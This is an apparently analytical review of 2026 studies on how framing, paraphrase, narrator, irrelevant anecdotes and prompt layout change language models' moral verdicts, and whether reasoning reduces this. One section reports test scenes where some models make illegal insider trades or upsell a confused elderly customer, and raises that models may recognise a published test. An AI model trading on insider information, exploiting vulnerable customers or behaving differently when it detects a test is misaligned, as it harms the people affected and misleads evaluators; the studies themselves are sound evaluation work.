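Without cards, four of the six models had a larger gap than the 50 points Tversky and Kahneman found in people. The outbreak is the only scenario about human lives, and it was the one where wording still had a clear effect on GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o when they could read cards. In every other scenario, they chose the sure option at least 96.7 percent of the time. When the outbreak text said that 400 people would die, they chose it 73 and 66 percent of the time, respectively.

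Chandramouli and Gernand suggest that these models may recognise a textbook problem or react to the mention of deaths, but they tested neither idea. They also concede that the two outbreak versions may not be exact complements. They describe an outbreak expected to "affect" 600 people, so those the programme doesn't save won't necessarily die. They also say that 200 people are saved "for certain", which is easy to read as "at least 200".

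Wording can shift the probabilities a model gives its options without changing its choice, so counting only changed choices can miss a framing effect. Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026), in *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, tested Jev, a fast model that returns a choice and a probability for each option instead of text. On the original disease problem, Jev chose the sure programme in all 500 responses about gains and in 97 percent of those about losses, but the loss wording raised the probability it gave to the gamble by 34 percentage points on average. In an edited version, Jev always chose the sure programme, and the loss wording lowered the gamble's probability by about 11 percentage points.

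Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, had seven models answer yes, no or uncertain to requests for advice on health, money, education and careers, and legal matters. One question was whether to start a treatment that a doctor recommends. The gain wording gave a 60 percent chance that the treatment would lead to a good outcome, and the loss wording gave a 40 percent chance that it would not. The wording changed the answer in 32.4 percent of cases, but it turned a yes into a no or the reverse in only 0.63 percent. Most often, a model that was uncertain under the gain wording said no under the loss wording. In a follow-up with three of the models, answers differed 7.1 percent of the time when the same prompt was repeated and 34.3 percent of the time when the wordings were opposite, so noise explains only a small part of the effect.

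### Wordings that add facts

Two descriptions are equivalent only if a reader given one can work out the other. If one version of the disease problem added that the vaccine was scarce, or that survivors would live in constant pain, a model could rightly change its verdict. Chandramouli and Gernand's cards add facts of this kind, and most of them count against the gamble, which takes effect later, has more side effects and harms more people if it fails. A model that moves to the sure option after reading them may be responding sensibly to new information, so the smaller gaps in the last column don't show that it became less sensitive to wording.

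*Framing Matters* (Hwang, Kim and colleagues, 2026), which offers a method for making models less sensitive to framing, has the same problem. Its benchmark has 24,070 cases, including 1,156 moral dilemmas and 453 medical triage decisions. It retells a case in terms of particular values, describes the consequences as near or distant in time, or makes them more vivid, but doesn't use gains and losses. Three small open models changed their decision 28.6 percent of the time on average. In the moral dilemmas, retelling the case through different values changed 33 to 43 percent of decisions, compared with 12 to 14 percent for plain paraphrases. Extra vividness changed hardly more decisions than paraphrasing did.

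But some of these retellings also change the information given. In one example, a post with "harmful ideology" becomes "a contested idea raising an open debate". A moderator who reads only the second description doesn't learn that the post is harmful, and has less reason to remove it. Likewise, a decision can depend on whether a consequence arrives this week or in several months. The flip rate therefore includes both presentation effects and reasonable responses to different information.

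Hwang and colleagues' remedy, VALIGN, doesn't use reasoning. It works on a model's hidden states, the lists of numbers that represent the text inside the network. First it anchors the decision to a stable set of values. Then it pushes the hidden states in a direction that fits the model's own values, and finally it removes the directions that respond to time and vividness. For a single direction $u$ of length one, removing it from a hidden state $h$ means replacing $h$ with

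$$h'=h-(h\cdot u)\,u,$$

which leaves everything in $h$ except the part that points along $u$. VALIGN reduced flips for every kind of framing, whereas the simpler fixes that Hwang and colleagues tried, including changes to the prompt, increased them.

Emotional detail is a milder addition, and some evidence suggests that reasoning-trained models can apply rules without being affected by it. In *The Paradox of Robustness* (2026), adding an emotional story to a case shifted the decisions of OpenAI's o3-mini by 0.7 points and those of DeepSeek R1 by 3.3 points in the opposite direction. Neither shift was statistically significant, but the confidence intervals reach at least 10 points on either side of zero, so a moderate effect remains possible.

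### Does thinking first help?

Nobody seems to have published the obvious experiment, which is to describe the same lives as saved or lost to one model with thinking switched on and off. The closest evidence involves decisions with stakes other than lives, or wordings that are not strictly equivalent.

Payne compared Claude Sonnet 4 with and without thinking on business, sporting and military decisions. Each offered a safe, a moderate and a risky option, scored 0, 1 and 2. The framing effect is the average score under loss wording minus the average under gain wording, with 25 runs of each. In a border dispute it was 0.64 without thinking and 0.56 with it, and in a maritime crisis 0.44 and 0.40. The largest effect came from a championship game, at 1.80 without thinking and 1.68 with it. In that scenario the team is level in the gain version but 15 points behind in the loss version, which gives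 it good reason to take risks. Thinking reduced these effects only slightly, but some of the remaining difference may have been justified.

Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, reached a more favourable result when they compared 20 models on gambles for money. Reasoning models were largely insensitive to gain and loss framing, while conversational models were highly sensitive. Chandramouli and Gernand cite this finding as their reason for leaving reasoning models out. But Ge and colleagues' loss version turns winnings into losses, so it changes the outcomes as well as the wording. In one pair, the choice is between an 80 percent chance of winning 5,000 dollars and a certain 3,500. The gamble is better because it is worth 4,000 on average. When the same amounts are losses, the gamble costs 4,000 on average, so the certain loss of 3,500 is better. Ge and colleagues therefore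 count a model as consistent if it switches options.

A model can therefore pass by working out averages, which reasoning training makes models good at. In the disease problem, both programmes save 200 lives on average, so the calculation doesn't favour either. A reasoning model would have to choose between them on some other basis, and the wording could still influence its choice.

Reasoning did not measurably reduce bias in managerial decisions. In *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, Kraishan (2026) tested six biases, including framing, by switching thinking on and off in Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.1 and by comparing reasoning models from DeepSeek and Qwen with their non-reasoning counterparts. On a scale where 1 is the largest possible bias, the reasoning versions were 0.031 more biased on average, a difference that could be due to chance. In all seven models, framing shifted answers in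 the opposite direction from the shift seen in humans. The average pools all six biases and includes only five framing items, so it could hide a modest benefit for framing alone. An earlier comparison that Kraishan cites did find two reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, more resistant to framing.

Telling a model to ignore the framing helps somewhat. Zhang and colleagues instructed three models to identify the chances of success and failure before giving advice, and to ignore whether the outcome was phrased positively or negatively. The share of answers that changed with the wording fell from 34.2 to 22.8 percent. Stating both chances in the prompt cut it to 6.7 percent, about the noise floor. This is unsurprising, because it makes the gain and loss versions identical.

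The clearest benefit from reasoning comes from a preregistered experiment on gambles, which involved neither moral questions nor a comparison of gains with losses. The experimenter gave 28 pairs of bets, one with a likely small payoff and the other with an unlikely large one, to Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4-Pro, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and GPT-5.5. In separate conversations, the models said which bet they would choose and what price they would sell each for. A consistent model puts the higher price on the bet it would choose. If a model chooses the likelier bet with probability $c$ and prices that bet higher with probability $v$, the two answers conflict at the rate $c(1-v)+(1-c)v$. The same formula gives the rate at which verdicts flip between two wordings. However the separate answers are paired, the conflict rate is at least $|c-v|$. With $c=0.8$ and $v=0.35$, for example, the rate is 59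 percent and the minimum is 45 percent.

Every model was more consistent at its highest reasoning setting than at its lowest, and the average conflict rate fell from 48.4 to 30.7 percent. Most of that drop came from models answering each question more predictably, which cut the conflict caused by variation between runs from 14.2 to 3.6 points. The systematic conflict between choosing and pricing fell only from 34.2 to 27.1 points, so about four fifths of it remained. If the disease problem works the same way, a model that thinks longer would more reliably pick the sure programme when outcomes are described as lives saved, and more reliably gamble when they are described as deaths.

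## Paraphrases, irrelevant details and the wording of the question

A model's verdict should be most stable when only the wording of a question changes and nothing in it is reversed. Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, tested this on five models with thinking switched on and off: Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5-397B. Each model had the same trained weights in both modes, so any difference between a model's two modes comes from the setting or from chance.

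Madur wrote 100 scenarios. Twenty form ten pairs, each describing one case in two wordings, and thirty form ten triplets, each telling one story three times with a different person. The other fifty are trolley problems, questions about values such as loyalty and authority, and current disputes such as autonomous weapons. Every model answered each scenario three times in each mode. The prompt asked for the verdict first and then two or three sentences of reasoning, so a model with thinking off gave its verdict before writing any reasons.

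| Model | Paraphrase pairs with matching verdicts, thinking off → on | Triplets with differing verdicts, thinking off → on | Mean reasoning tokens per call, thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 → 9 of 10 | 1 → 1 of 10 | 33 |
| GPT-5.5 | 9 → 9 | 2 → 1 | 84 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 9 → 9 | 1 → 1 | 532 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 10 → 9 | 3 → 1 | 912 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 10 → 10 | 2 → 1 | 2,639 |

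### Ten pairs of paraphrases

With thinking off, the models gave matching verdicts on 48 of the 50 pairs. With thinking on, the number fell to 46, because Claude and DeepSeek each matched on one fewer pair. A change of one pair in ten is well within chance. Madur puts the uncertainty at about 20 percentage points either way, and in some configurations identical calls produced different verdicts on as many as 7 of the 100 scenarios. The test therefore shows that these models withstand simple paraphrases well, but with only two pairs left to improve, it had almost no room to show that thinking helps.

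The amount of thinking also varied too much for "thinking on" to count as a single treatment. Claude had a budget of 1,024 tokens and used 33 on average, which is a sentence or two. Qwen used 80 times as many. Gemini's "off" setting was its lowest level of thinking, because Google offers no way to turn thinking off in that model.

Across all 100 scenarios, turning thinking on changed the majority verdict in 1 percent of cases for Claude and Gemini, 6 percent for GPT-5.5, 8 percent for DeepSeek and 9 percent for Qwen. The models also had to name the ethical theory that justified each verdict, and that label changed more often, in 9 to 19 percent of cases.

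Madur also reports that thinking increased agreement between the models on 21 scenarios where they had disagreed. The average number of model pairs in agreement, out of ten, rose from 5.4 to 6.7. But Madur chose those 21 scenarios because the models disagreed on them with thinking off. Some of that disagreement was probably chance, so a second run without thinking would also tend to show more agreement. On the 79 scenarios where all five models had agreed, agreement could only fall, and it fell on four.

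### Insider trading under different names

Wording mattered far more than it did with short questions in Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, where models act as agents in longer scripted scenes. In one scene, taken from an earlier experiment on deception, the model works as a trader under pressure and can profit from illegal insider information. The violation rate is the share of runs in which it makes the illegal trade.

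Libert and colleagues separately varied the AI system's name, the company's name, the manager's name, the traded stock's name, the formatting, the names of the software tools and the wording of the messages. They also changed the tool names and wording together, and tried a full rewrite. The facts relevant to the decision stayed the same. They ran each version 300 times. The spread is the highest violation rate among the versions minus the lowest.

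| Model | Spread in violation rate |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 88.7 points |
| Mistral Small 3.2 24B | 71.3 points |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 70.7 points |
| Qwen3 235B | 48.7 points |
| Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5, GPT-OSS 120B | 0 (no violations) |

Repeated runs of an unchanged prompt differed by only 3 to 10 points. Changes to the wording had the largest effect, scoring above 0.53 on a scale of association from 0 to 1. Changes to the company name and the formatting scored between 0.20 and 0.25, and changes to the other names between 0.11 and 0.16. Libert and colleagues suggest that the effect grows with the amount of text changed.

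GPT-5, GPT-OSS 120B and Claude 4 Sonnet were all perfectly steady because they never made the insider trade. The first two are reasoning-trained models, while Claude 4 Sonnet thinks at length only when a developer turns that on. The study did not compare any model with and without reasoning, so it can't show whether reasoning made them steady. Libert and colleagues point out that the models may have a firm disposition against insider trading, or that training may have taught them to recognise a published test.

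To avoid that problem, they wrote three new scenes and ran nine models on them. In one, an agent monitoring a factory detects a chemical leak but has orders to wait for legal review. In another, a support agent could sell a confused elderly customer an upgrade. In the third, a customer asks a financial service's agent about its data policy, and the agent is supposed to send a link instead of answering. Each scene had five full paraphrases at each of five levels of severity, and they ran every combination 100 times.

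Their stability score subtracts noise from the variance between paraphrases, much as one can subtract the noise floor from a flip rate. At one level of severity, let $s^2$ be the variance of the five rates and $\bar p$ their average. Then

$$\sigma^2_{\text{between}}=\max\Big(0,\; s^2-\frac{\bar p(1-\bar p)}{100}\Big),\qquad S=1-\sqrt{\frac{\text{mean of }\sigma^2_{\text{between}}\text{ over the levels}}{0.30}}.$$

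The fraction is the variance expected by chance from 100 runs, and 0.30 is the largest variance that five rates can have. If three paraphrases always led to one action and two always led to the other, at every level, $S$ would be 0. If the systematic differences between paraphrases had a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, $S$ would be about 0.91.

At a single level of severity, paraphrasing changed Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate by up to 99 points, GPT-5.4's by up to 97 and that of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google released as a thinking model, by up to 77. Mistral Large had the smallest maximum change, at 46 points. Even for a model that acted at random, chance would spread five such rates by only about 12 points on average. Thinking evidently did not make Gemini's answers stable across paraphrases, though they might have been even less stable without it.

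Claude Sonnet 4.6 also answered all ten of Madur's pairs consistently with thinking off, so the same model can look very consistent in one study and very inconsistent in another. The difference probably lies in the questions. Madur asked short questions, and on most of them the models strongly favored one answer, which also made Huang's models consistent. Libert and colleagues built scenes in which both actions are defensible, then raised the stakes until some models switched answers. In the scene with the elderly customer, Claude recommended the upgrade in 96 percent of runs at the lowest price and 2 percent at the highest. Somewhere between those prices it was close to evenly split, and there a few words could change its answer.

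In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026), models had to assign blame in conflicts, and verdicts that blamed everyone or no one flipped 2.7 times as often as verdicts that blamed one party. Madur's two mismatches with thinking off were also in contested cases, one about a friend's fraud and the other about a transplant. A fair test of whether reasoning helps with paraphrases would therefore use cases where the model is nearly undecided without reasoning, which neither study did.

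### The person in the story

Madur's triplets vary who the story is about, for example by race, religion, age or occupation. With thinking off, DeepSeek gave differing verdicts within three triplets, GPT-5.5 and Qwen within two each, and Claude and Gemini within one each. With thinking on, all five models did so within one triplet each, so the total fell from nine of 50 to five.

But some of these details matter morally. In one triplet, the person stealing from a supermarket is an unemployed parent whose children have not eaten for two days, a working-class parent whose pay is late, or a middle-class professional who simply doesn't pay. With thinking off, DeepSeek accepted the first two thefts and condemned the third. Madur counts this as demographic inconsistency, although the professional has no need that could excuse the theft. A model that gave all three the same verdict would score better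 on this measure, even though its moral judgment would be worse.

This theft triplet accounts for all the inconsistency that remained with thinking on. None of its versions is on Madur's list of scenarios where the models disagreed with thinking off, so all five must have split it the way DeepSeek did. Gemini changed only one verdict with thinking on, on a trolley problem, so it still split the theft triplet. The other models still agreed with Gemini on that triplet, because thinking broke up a unanimous verdict on only four scenarios, none about theft. Every model had exactly one inconsistent triplet left, so it was this one. Without it, the count falls from four of 45 to none.

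That is a better result for reasoning than Madur claims, but it rests on four changes. If thinking had no effect and each change were equally likely to go either way, all four would go the same way one time in eight. The changes also come from only three stories, about killing an abuser, an allocation that depends on age, and harm done by a professional. Some people believe a younger patient has a stronger claim to scarce treatment, so a verdict that changes with age may have a reason behind it. Madur's count also doesn't show whether the harsher verdicts fell on disadvantaged people, because it records only whether verdicts within a triplet differed.

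### A bad smell before the dilemma

Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) tested more plainly irrelevant details in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* by placing short, unrelated anecdotes before moral questions. A pleasant anecdote describes a quiet Saturday breakfast, a neutral one describes someone brushing out an elaborate hairdo, and an unpleasant one describes a foul-smelling drunk who grabs your sleeve at a station. The researchers removed anecdotes about severe events, such as a death in the family, because grief might excuse someone from a duty. They began each dilemma with "Later" to separate it from the anecdote.

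The dilemmas came from MoralChoice, the collection behind the OMIT benchmark. Shaw and colleagues looked at dilemmas where one of the two actions follows a common moral rule, such as not deceiving people, and the other violates it. They measured $p_f/(p_f+p_v)$, averaged over both option orders, where $p_f$ and $p_v$ are the probabilities that the model gives to following and violating the rule. The table gives this figure for the dilemmas with a clearly better answer, such as whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run.

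| Model | No anecdote | Pleasant | Neutral | Unpleasant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 97.6% | 98.1% | 97.9% | 95.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 96.2% | 74.7% | 75.7% | 66.5% |
| Qwen3 4B | 98.0% | 99.1% | 98.8% | 86.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8% | 99.7% | 99.6% | 98.8% |

An unpleasant anecdote lowered the figure for every model, but by different amounts and probably for different reasons. Llama lost about 30 points. A neutral anecdote also lowered its figure by 20 points, so most of the drop came from having any unrelated text before the question. Qwen's drop came from the unpleasant content, because the neutral anecdote did no harm. GPT-4.1, the largest model, hardly changed. *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026) similarly found that adding emotions such as pride or fear to a situation reversed up to 20 percent of binary judgments, and that more capable models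 were less susceptible.

Telling models to ignore irrelevant circumstances did not reliably reduce the effect, and increased it in Gemma and Llama. When Shaw and colleagues turned on reasoning, the effect shrank but did not disappear. They tested this only on the clear-cut dilemmas, where models rarely choose the wrong action without an anecdote. Their main results limited answers to three tokens, which leaves no room for reasoning.

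The models' reasoning shows how an anecdote can still affect their answers. In one case, Qwen3 4B noted that a roommate in the anecdote did not value cleanliness, inferred that "maybe the user is in a bad mood", and considered what someone in that mood would be likely to do. Shaw and colleagues think the model confused what is right with what is probable. The prompt encourages this confusion because it describes what "you" have just been through and then asks which action "you" would do. A person's mood affects what they will do, but not what they ought to do. Asking which action is right would show whether a model that reasons still gives weight to the anecdote.

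### "Should I?" and "Is it permissible?"

The wording of the question has produced one misleading finding about reasoning. The trolley study comparing GPT-4o with the reasoning-trained o1-mini concluded that o1-mini was decisively more utilitarian. Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, repeated the study with GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, which do not reason before answering, and with the reasoning-trained o3 and o3-mini. OpenAI had retired o1-mini by then.

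The original prompt reads "You know the Trolley Problem. Should I pull the lever?" and asks for a yes or no and the number of deaths. Himmelreich changed it in three ways, one at a time. The reversed version asks for "No or Yes". The described version describes the problem instead of naming it. The version Himmelreich calls neutral asks "Is it morally permissible to pull the lever?" The table gives the percentage of yes answers among 100 responses to each version.

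| Dilemma and model | Original | Reversed | Described | Permissible | Highest minus lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trolley, GPT-4o | 14 | 14 | 100 | 99 | 86 |
| Trolley, GPT-4o mini | 100 | 88 | 100 | 100 | 12 |
| Trolley, o3-mini | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Trolley, o3 | 86 | 94 | 94 | 97 | 11 |
| Footbridge, GPT-4o | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Footbridge, GPT-4o mini | 7 | 0 | 0 | 92 | 92 |
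| Footbridge, o3-mini | 2 | 2 | 71 | 53 | 69 |
| Footbridge, o3 | 5 | 6 | 43 | 9 | 38 |

On the original trolley prompt, GPT-4o answered yes 14 percent of the time and no 17 percent. The rest of the time it refused or gave no clear answer. Counting only the yes answers makes it look reluctant to pull the lever, but it mostly didn't choose either option. When it stopped refusing or evading, it said yes almost every time, like the reasoning models.

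Himmelreich attributes the refusals to the request for advice, "Should I…?", which may trigger safety training. That can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4o answered yes every time to the version that described the dilemma and still asked "Should I…?" Either describing the dilemma or not asking for advice was enough to end the refusals, so they seem to depend on asking for advice about a dilemma that is named but not described.

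Refusals also hid an effect of option order in the footbridge dilemma. On the original prompt, o3-mini refused 86 percent of the time and o3 55 percent. Putting "No" before "Yes" cut refusals to 52 and 28 percent, and raised the share of no answers from 12 to 46 percent for o3-mini and from 40 to 66 percent for o3. The share of yes answers barely changed, so counting only those would miss the effect.

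Himmelreich concludes that reasoning makes answers to the trolley problem robust. The last column supports this when the reasoning models are compared with GPT-4o, but GPT-4o mini's answers are about as stable as o3's. That stability is weak evidence, though, because GPT-4o mini answered yes to every version of the question, including one that reversed the meanings of "yes" and "no", so it may not have been giving verdicts at all. On the footbridge problem, the reasoning models varied widely, whereas GPT-4o almost always answered no. All four models come from one company, and none was tested both with and without reasoning.

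The permissibility question also changes the meaning, not just the wording. Someone may think that pushing the man is permissible and still advise against it, so answering no to "Should I…?" and yes to the permissibility question can be consistent. Saying that one should push him but that it is not permissible is inconsistent, because whatever one should do must also be permissible. Yet o3 said yes to "Should I…?" in 43 percent of the described cases and to the permissibility question in only 9 percent. The two prompts also differ in whether they tell the story, so the mismatch may come from how o3 treats a famous dilemma it knows by name. Asking both questions about the same described story would test this.

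The date of testing can also confound comparisons between wordings. GPT-4o answered yes to the original trolley prompt in 30 percent of responses on 5 March 2026 and in 14 percent on 14 March, although the prompt and the model version were identical. Himmelreich suspects a change in OpenAI's safety filters, which are separate from the model's weights. An experimenter who tested one wording on the first date and another on the second could have mistaken this 16-point drop for an effect of wording. Alternating the wordings on the same day avoids this problem.

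### Active and passive voice

The choice between active and passive voice could affect a model's answer to a moral question, because the passive lets a writer leave out who acts, but there is little direct evidence. *Contextual StereoSet* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026), a study of how context affects stereotyping in models, includes a small test in which a witness to a minor crime can turn to the police, family or a neighbour. GPT-3.5 chose the police 13.2 points less often when the prompt read "a car was broken into" instead of "someone broke into a car".

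This evidence comes from one old model, and Basu and Chakraborty call their story tests exploratory. The model also predicted what a character would do rather than judging what is right. No published experiment appears to test whether reasoning reduces the effect of voice on moral verdicts.

An experiment comparing active and passive wording would need to name the agent in both versions. "You push the man" and "the man is pushed by you" describe the same act. "The man is pushed" leaves out who did it, which matters to a reader who thinks killing is worse than letting die. With matched sentences, a model that reasoned could remove the effect of the wording by restating the passive version as an active one before judging.

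## Narrator, placement of instructions and surrounding cues

People who ask a model about a quarrel usually tell the story from their own side, and the company running the chatbot adds its own instructions around their words. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, Tom van Nuenen and Pratik Sachdeva measured how much each changes the verdict, even though neither changes what happened. They collected 2,939 posts from r/AmItheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5 72B judged each original post three times and each of eleven altered versions once, for a total of 35,268 judgments of originals and 129,156 of altered posts.

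Each verdict blamed the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one, or called for more information. The models gave the verdict first and then explained it in one paragraph, so no written reasoning came before the answer.

Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the altered versions. Surface edits removed a sentence, changed a trivial detail or added an irrelevant one, such as a remark about the weather. Changes of viewpoint retold the story in the third person, or kept the first person but dropped every reference to Reddit. Persuasion cues added a sentence that made the narrator look better or worse. The table gives the percentage of verdicts that changed.

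| Model | Surface edits | Changes of viewpoint | Persuasion cues | Published noise floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 7.3 | 17.2 | 12.1 | 3.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7.1 | 22.8 | 10.7 | 6.2 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 8.2 | 27.0 | 10.6 | 13.4 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 7.6 | 30.2 | 10.0 | 9.8 |
| All four | 7.5 | 24.3 | 10.8 | 8.3 |

### Are the surface edits only noise?

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva treat the 7.5 percent flip rate for surface changes as noise because it is below their average noise floor of 8.3 percent, but the two figures measure different things. The noise floor is the share of posts on which three runs of the same prompt did not all agree. The flip rate compares one verdict on the altered post with the most common of the three original verdicts.

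Suppose a model gives one verdict with probability $p$ and another with probability $1-p$, and let $x=p(1-p)$. Then

$$P(\text{three runs do not all agree})=3x,\qquad P(\text{a new run differs from the majority of three})=x(1+4x).$$

Since $x$ is at most 1/4, repetition alone would produce a flip rate between one third and two thirds of the published noise floor. That range is 1.3 to 2.6 percent for GPT-4.1 and 2.1 to 4.1 percent for Claude, below their respective flip rates of 7.3 and 7.1 percent under surface edits. For DeepSeek it is 4.5 to 8.9 percent, which includes the observed 8.2 percent. Surface edits therefore seem to have had a small effect on at least GPT-4.1 and Claude.

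Some of these edits may also have removed relevant details. In one post about body image, Gemini deleted the sentence giving the narrator's height and weight.

### Who tells the story

Changes of viewpoint affected verdicts much more than noise can explain. Verdicts changed in 27.3 percent of cases when the story moved to the third person and called the poster "the main person", and in 21.3 percent when it stayed in the first person without the Reddit references. Verdicts shifted from blaming one party to blaming both or neither.

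Part of this effect may come from the question rather than the narrator, because van Nuenen and Sachdeva asked a different question for each version. For the original posts, the models chose from the forum's abbreviations, such as YTA for "You're the Asshole", with definitions in the forum's style. For the third-person versions, they chose from labels such as "Main_At_Fault". The 24.3 percent therefore reflects both the change in narration and the new labels, and Oh and Demberg found that labels alone can shift choices. Having the models judge the original posts with the neutral labels would separate the two effects.

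Changing the narrator can also give a judge a reason to decide differently. A first-person account is one side's testimony, and a reader may suspect that it leaves out something embarrassing. A third-person account with the same details looks like the report of someone with no stake in the quarrel, so the reader may trust it more. This matters less when someone asks a model to judge the story strictly as told.

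Persuasion cues are even harder to call irrelevant. "This isn't the first time I've reacted this way" is evidence of a habit, so a model may be reasonable to blame the narrator more. A remark that most people thought the narrator had overreacted is weaker evidence, but it raised the share of verdicts against the narrator by 4.3 percentage points, the largest shift among cues that increased blame.

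Self-justifying remarks raised blame for the narrator by 1.9 points across all posts. In one post, a man making tea questions whether his girlfriend should have Earl Grey, because caffeine makes her anxious. Three of the four models blamed no one when the post ended with a question about his own behaviour, but three of the four blamed him when it ended with "I don't think I did anything wrong here". The models seem to have treated his confidence as a fault, although his actions were the same in both versions.

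### Where the instructions go and when the model explains

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva then kept the posts unchanged and varied the layout of the request. In the explanation-first layout, the model wrote its paragraph of analysis before its verdict. Another layout moved the instructions into the system message, a text that developers place before a conversation and users usually don't see. In the free-form layout, the model received only the post, and a classifier inferred the verdict from its reply. The table gives the percentage of verdicts that differed from those under the original layout, on 100 posts per model.

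| Model | Explanation first | Instructions in system message | Free-form reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 21 | 39 | 47 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 13 | 11 | 53 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 27 | 19 | 51 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 30 | 21 | 69 |
| All four | 22.8 | 22.5 | 55.0 |

Asking a model to explain before it gives a verdict is a short form of chain-of-thought prompting, related to the principle-first prompt that reduced omission bias in most of Lee and colleagues' models. Here it changed 22.8 percent of verdicts. Verdicts that blamed one party alone fell from 71.0 to 67.2 percent, while those that blamed both sides or neither became more common. This shift is plausible, since writing about a quarrel first gives the model room to cover what each side did.

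This result compares verdicts given with and without reasoning first, so it shows that reasoning changes verdicts but not whether it makes them more stable when a post is presented differently. To test that, an experimenter would have to present a post and its third-person version with the explanation first, do the same with the verdict first, and check whether fewer verdicts changed between versions when the explanation came first.

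Moving the instructions changed 39 percent of GPT-4.1's verdicts, although GPT-4.1 was the most consistent model when a prompt was repeated. The prompts that Van Nuenen and Sachdeva print define the verdicts more briefly in the system message, although they describe the instructions as identical in both places. The shorter definition of "no one is at fault", for instance, omits the original's statements that nobody needs to be held accountable and that "shit happens". This rewording may account for some of the changed verdicts.

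The 55 percent free-form figure is a poor measure of how often the models' judgments changed, because it also reflects replies without a clear verdict and classifier errors. Without instructions, the models gave no clear verdict in 21.0 percent of replies, and the share that blamed the narrator fell from 38.2 to 9.2 percent. Many users who ask a chatbot about a quarrel would receive this kind of supportive advice. Two people who read a sample of the replies agreed with the classifier's five-way verdicts only 47.5 and 55.9 percent of the time, and with each other 67.8 percent of the time. Whether a reply blamed the narrator at all was much easier to classify.

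Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that layout affects verdicts more than any change to the story, but their sample makes this hard to establish. They chose the texts for the layout test so that GPT-4.1's four kinds of blame appeared equally often, whereas more than half of all the original verdicts blamed the other party. The sample therefore contains a much larger share of the unstable verdicts that blame everyone or no one. Its noise should also be higher, and the study reports no noise floor for it.

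### Reasoning models under different layouts

If a model works out who was at fault before it answers, the layout of the request should matter less. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested this with o3-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking, DeepSeek R1 and QwQ-32B, all from early 2025. Each model judged all 1,200 texts in the sample, 1,100 of them altered posts, under the three layouts that ask for a fixed verdict.

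They report that the four models flipped 19.4 percent of verdicts overall. QwQ flipped the most, at 22.9 percent, followed by DeepSeek R1 at 18.7, Claude at 18.3 and o3-mini at 17.2. They call the rates comparable to the 22 to 28 percent of verdicts that differed between any two of these layouts for the ordinary models.

Those figures aren't directly comparable, because the 22 to 28 percent comes from only 100 unaltered posts. The 19.4 percent is also hard to reconcile with the paper's appendix, which compares all the models on the full sample. There, verdicts differed between two layouts 22.1 percent of the time on average for the reasoning models and 27.3 percent for the ordinary models. The table gives the appendix figures for each pair.

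| Ordinary model → reasoning model | Same verdict in all three layouts | Average disagreement between two layouts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off → on | 67.8% → 69.2% | 22.4% → 21.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 → DeepSeek R1 | 58.6% → 61.3% | 29.2% → 27.0% |
| Qwen2.5 72B → QwQ-32B | 59.6% → 64.0% | 28.8% → 25.1% |
| GPT-4.1 → o3-mini | 58.9% → 78.4% | 28.9% → 14.9% |

DeepSeek R1, not QwQ, is the least stable reasoning model on this measure. The reasoning version is more stable in all four pairs, but only the OpenAI pair shows a large gain, and o3-mini differs from GPT-4.1 in much besides reasoning. QwQ and Qwen2.5 differ greatly in size. The Claude pair is the cleanest comparison, because it is one model with reasoning turned on or off, and its gain is 1.4 points. DeepSeek R1, trained from the same base as V3, gained 2.7 points. With about 1,100 texts per model, chance could account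 for gains that small.

The Claude result is also surprising. With thinking off, Claude gives its verdict first in one layout and after a paragraph of analysis in another. With thinking on, it has already reasoned before writing either the verdict or the explanation, so their order should hardly matter. Yet its average disagreement between layouts fell by only 1.2 points. Either the reasoning left the verdict unsettled enough for the layout to change it, or the layout affected the reasoning itself. Repeated runs would show how much of the remaining disagreement is noise.

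The reasoning models also failed to return a usable answer more often, and the comparison leaves out those cases. DeepSeek R1 failed on 9.5 percent of texts when it had to explain first, against 0.3 percent when it gave the verdict first. If it failed more often on hard cases, its reported agreement rate is too high.

### Re-checking and hard cases

Reasoning traces, the text that a model writes before its answer, sometimes include re-checking, such as a passage questioning whether a judgment is too harsh or building the best case for the person about to be blamed. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva used Gemini 2.5 Flash to look for re-checking in 9,831 traces from Claude, DeepSeek R1 and QwQ. (OpenAI does not show o3-mini's traces.) In their main text, they report finding it in 45.8 percent of the traces. The verdicts agreed across all three layouts 37.9 percent of the time when a model re-checked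 under every layout, compared with 76.2 percent when it never re-checked.

This does not show that re-checking makes models less consistent, because hard cases could cause both the re-checking and the instability. A post in which both sides behaved badly gives a model more to reconsider and also leaves it closer to undecided, so a small change of layout can tip the verdict. The models agreed with one another on 24.6 percent of the posts with the most re-checking and 81.7 percent of those with the least, as one would expect if the heavily re-checked posts were close calls.

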